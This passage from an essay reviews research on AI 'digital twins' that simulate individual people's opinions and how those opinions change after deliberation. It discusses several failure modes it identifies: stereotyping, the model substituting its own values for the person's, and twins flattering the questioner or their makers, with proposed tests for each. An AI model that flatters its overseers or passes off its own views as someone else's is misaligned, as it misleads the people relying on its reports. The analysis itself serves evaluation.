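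Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the first model's activations, but they did no better than the predictor with only the transcript. The tools' output usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see, but almost never indicated that this part of the prompt had caused the behaviour.

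Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours were simple, and that the tools may still be useful for learning what a model believed. They also studied models' own behaviour rather than the people models represent. The result hardly matters for the question about the engineers, because the makers can delete the word "independent" and run the twin again. The makers would need the tools for questions that rerunning can't settle, such as whether the model internally predicts that the real Maria would disagree with her twin. Finding that out is an example of what ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge.

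### Predicting a change of mind

The proposals need more than Maria's present opinions, so a closer test is whether models can predict how people's views change after they deliberate. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used the results of America in One Room, the long weekend of political discussion. They gave language models the party, age, income and ten other facts about each of 526 participants. The models answered questions as these people, read balanced briefing material, and answered again. Five of the questions were about the opposing party, such as whether its supporters think clearly. The table shows how much hostility changed on those five questions, using a 0-to-10 scale.

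| | Average change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

GPT-5.1's imitations became more hostile, while the real people had become less hostile. Three other models' imitations also became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real people, and one model's imitations barely changed.

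Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the drop in people after a weekend of political discussion. So a simulated person can change her mind in the expected direction without considering any relevant arguments.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Thirteen facts is much less information than a twin gets, and the models only read the briefing, while the real participants also spent days talking to their opponents. Wali and Tayyab did try a version in which the simulated people saw one another's responses, but the results were similar.

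Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing twins in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. They used six models, including GPT-6-sol, to simulate people based on 498 real respondents' answers to the first survey, and had the simulated people discuss the question. The simulated people did not reproduce the real panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

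The same study shows that a simulated discussion can look convincing even when its members don't influence each other. In another experiment, the researchers put invented Korean citizens into groups of six, with three on each side of a policy question. The members exchanged arguments for three rounds, and between 35 and 50 per cent changed sides. In a second version, each member saw only its own earlier speeches, yet in five of the six models the groups ended with nearly the same balance of opinion as in the first version. Asking the question again without any discussion changed 16 per cent of answers.

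Members changed sides much less often when a line in the prompt reminded them of their starting position. This would matter in Leake's proposal, where Maria begins each round with notes from the last. If the AI predicted her the way these models do, a note that she was leaning towards the dam might fix her opinion for all later rounds, while omitting it might let her opinion drift for no reason.

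The kind of discussion also matters for real people. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports how people's views changed in 4,088 conversations with language models about policy. On questions from America in One Room, the spread of opinion (standard deviation) rose by 0.11, whereas the original weekend had reduced it by 0.13. So even a perfect prediction of what Maria would think "after discussion" would depend on whom she talked to.

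### Whose opinion the twin gives

A twin's reply can differ from the opinion of the person it represents. Maria herself may be tired or badly informed when she answers, but she is still giving her own opinion.

A twin should be somewhat sensitive to wording, because the real Maria is too. But its answers shouldn't change because of something that wouldn't affect hers, such as whether the model receives her survey answers as ordinary text or as structured data. Toubia and colleagues tried over a dozen ways of building and prompting twins, and accuracy stayed between 68 and 72 per cent. However, the average could stay stable even if many individual twins changed their answers in opposite directions. To measure the error, researchers could give people and their twins the same rewordings and compare how each person's answers change with how their twin's do.

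A twin stereotypes when it answers as a typical member of Maria's group would. Peng and colleagues found that twins with all 500 answers differed from twins with only demographic facts by 13 per cent of the scale on average, and from the actual people by 25 per cent. Park and colleagues' newer twins did better. Those with interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a prediction from her demographics. Twins with only a short self-description still agreed with the demographic prediction 15.6 points more often than with the person.

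The stereotype can also be false. Jang and colleagues asked whether environmental policy should prioritise stricter penalties over voluntary efforts. Only 32 per cent of their simulated Koreans over 60 chose penalties, the lowest share of any age group. In the real survey, 53 per cent of people over 60 did, a slightly higher share than among people in their twenties. The simulated people were also too alike. Two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of options on the original questionnaire 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people.

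The model may also substitute its own values for the person's. Toubia and colleagues asked people and their twins about a vaccine that has a 5 per cent risk of death but prevents a flu with a 10 per cent risk. About 45 per cent of people refused it, but only 4 per cent of their twins did. About 45 per cent of people supported more deportations, while 74 per cent of twins opposed them. Peng and colleagues found that twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than their originals and thought online targeting less intrusive. This bias would be particularly bad in a system that asks Maria how much an AI should decide for her.

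Not every model has a strong political bias of this kind. On 92 questions about ideology, Park and colleagues found that Opus 5.5's twins leaned by only 0.01 standard deviations when they had interviews and survey answers, and by 0.03 when they had only demographics. Researchers can look for a model's own opinions by asking it the same questions with no person to imitate. If the twins' errors are all in the direction of those answers, the model's opinions probably caused them.

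None of these studies directly tested whether the twins flatter the person asking, so this is harder to judge. Peng and colleagues found that twins matched people less well on questions where one answer makes a better impression, and that the twins seemed biased toward that answer. Wali and Tayyab distinguish flattering the user from what they call self-sycophancy, in which the model conforms to its own stereotype of the person it is imitating. To test for flattery directly, researchers could tell half of the twins that the questioner favours the dam and the other half that the questioner opposes it, and do the same with real people. People also try to please interviewers, so the twins' error would be only the difference between the effect on the twins and the effect on people.

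All of these tests need only answers that people can give now. The same errors are much harder to detect in a twin's answers after simulated reflection. Suppose Maria opposes the dam, her twin supports it after a simulated month of reading, and the model's own answers also favor it when it isn't imitating anyone. The twin would give the same reply whether it had read good arguments that would also have persuaded Maria or the model's own view had gradually replaced hers.

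The makers could rule out some explanations by running the month again. If the twin comes to support the dam after a month of gardening articles, the engineers' reports didn't persuade it. If a different company's model reaches the opposite conclusion from the same material, at least one of them is wrong about Maria. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since both models might have learned similar opinions from similar text.

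Testing the twin on Maria's present views can't replace checking it against her views after reflection either. According to Wali and Tayyab, GPT-5.1 reproduced people's opinions before a briefing but got the direction of the change afterward wrong. A deliberative poll can expose that kind of mistake for a weekend of reflection, because it records how real people's views changed. For longer reflection, the makers could compare the twin's answers only with their own sense of what a wiser Maria might say, so they couldn't detect a twin that flatters them by saying what they expect.
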